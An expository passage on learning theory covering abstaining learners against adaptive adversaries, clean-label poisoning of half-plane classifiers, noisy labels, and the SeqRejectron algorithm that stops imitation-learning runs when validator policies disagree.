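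| Unknown | Oblivious | VC dimension d | √(dT) | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Adaptive | Half-planes | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | Adaptive | Half-spaces in p dimensions | √T + p⁵ | p⁵√T | Blanchard and colleagues |

Because the bound on abstentions in the last row contains a factor of (log T)⁵, it stays above T until T is around 10^20, even for p = 2 and ignoring constants.

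Yu and Blanchard ask whether every class of finite VC dimension d allows an error of T^c times a polynomial in d, for some c below 1, against adaptive adversaries. Blanchard and colleagues' result for adaptive adversaries requires a finite reduction dimension, so it does not answer the question.

### Clean-label attacks and noisy labels

Adversaries can also insert correctly labelled points into ordinary training data to cause an error on one chosen test point, which is called a clean-label attack. Edelman and Goel contrast their result for half-planes with a 2021 finding by Avrim Blum and others that half-planes are not robustly learnable under these attacks without further assumptions. The sequential learner does better because it may abstain, and because an adversary who uses many insertions to spoil one ordinary point adds only one to the error.

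All these results assume correct labels. The 2025 thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* repairs inaccuracies in the proofs of Goel and colleagues and extends the clean-label adversary to random labels. It analyses a learner for thresholds when noise flips labels at random, and bounds both its mistakes and its abstentions. The main difficulty is deciding when to update, since a single flipped label could permanently eliminate f. The shattering argument has the same weakness, because an apparent mistake may only be a wrong label, so it no longer justifies shrinking V.

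### Stopping in the middle of a task

A program that copies an expert's actions also makes a sequence of decisions, but each action affects which states come next. In *Learning When to Stop*, the recordings from the test environment show the expert's states but not its actions. For a self-driving car, the training data could be sensor logs from its own fleet, and the test data could be dashcam footage from other cities. Applying Rejectron separately at each of H time steps requires a number of recorded runs that grows like H². The paper's main algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this quadratic growth by treating each run as a whole.

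SeqRejectron abstains by rejecting the rest of a run. It chooses a base policy, which is a rule for picking actions, and a few other policies called validators. The base policy and the validators all match every recorded action in the training runs. The learner follows the base policy until it reaches a state where at least one validator would act differently, and then it stops. For example, a car trained on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard.

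The validators should make the learner stop before the base policy disagrees with the unknown expert. Suppose an opponent draws a policy from any distribution over policies that fit the training runs, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. On a given test run, each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy. The opponent's policy therefore disagrees strictly before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

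By the minimax theorem for two-player games, the learner can then choose its validators at random so that this limit holds against every policy that fits, including the expert. The average share of recorded test runs in which the base policy departs from the expert before stopping is at most 1/(K + 1). This limit doesn't depend on H or the number of policies.

The bound on stopping in the training environment follows from the earlier count of rules, with whole runs in place of points. If there are N deterministic policies, the learner can choose the base policy and validators in at most N^(K+1) ways. None of the chosen policies departs from the expert on any of the n training runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of stopping early in a new training run is therefore at most

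[(K + 1) ln N + ln(1/δ)] / n.

For a million policies, nine validators, 100,000 training runs and δ = 0.05, this rate is 0.14%, however long the runs are. As with Rejectron, balancing it against the errors in the test environment makes both of order √((ln N)/n), up to logarithmic factors.

The length of a run, H, can still affect the guarantee, which bounds how much more loss the learner incurs than the expert before it stops. This bound grows with the largest possible loss of a run. That largest loss is H if the loss at each step can be as high as 1, but it doesn't depend on H if a run can include only a few errors that incur loss.

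When the expert chooses actions at random, a single disagreement is no longer a clear signal. SeqRejectron instead measures how much the policies' action probabilities differ, using a measure based on the Hellinger distance, and stops when the running total exceeds a set threshold. If no available policy matches the expert exactly, the learner penalises disagreement with the training runs instead of forbidding it, and the guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows.
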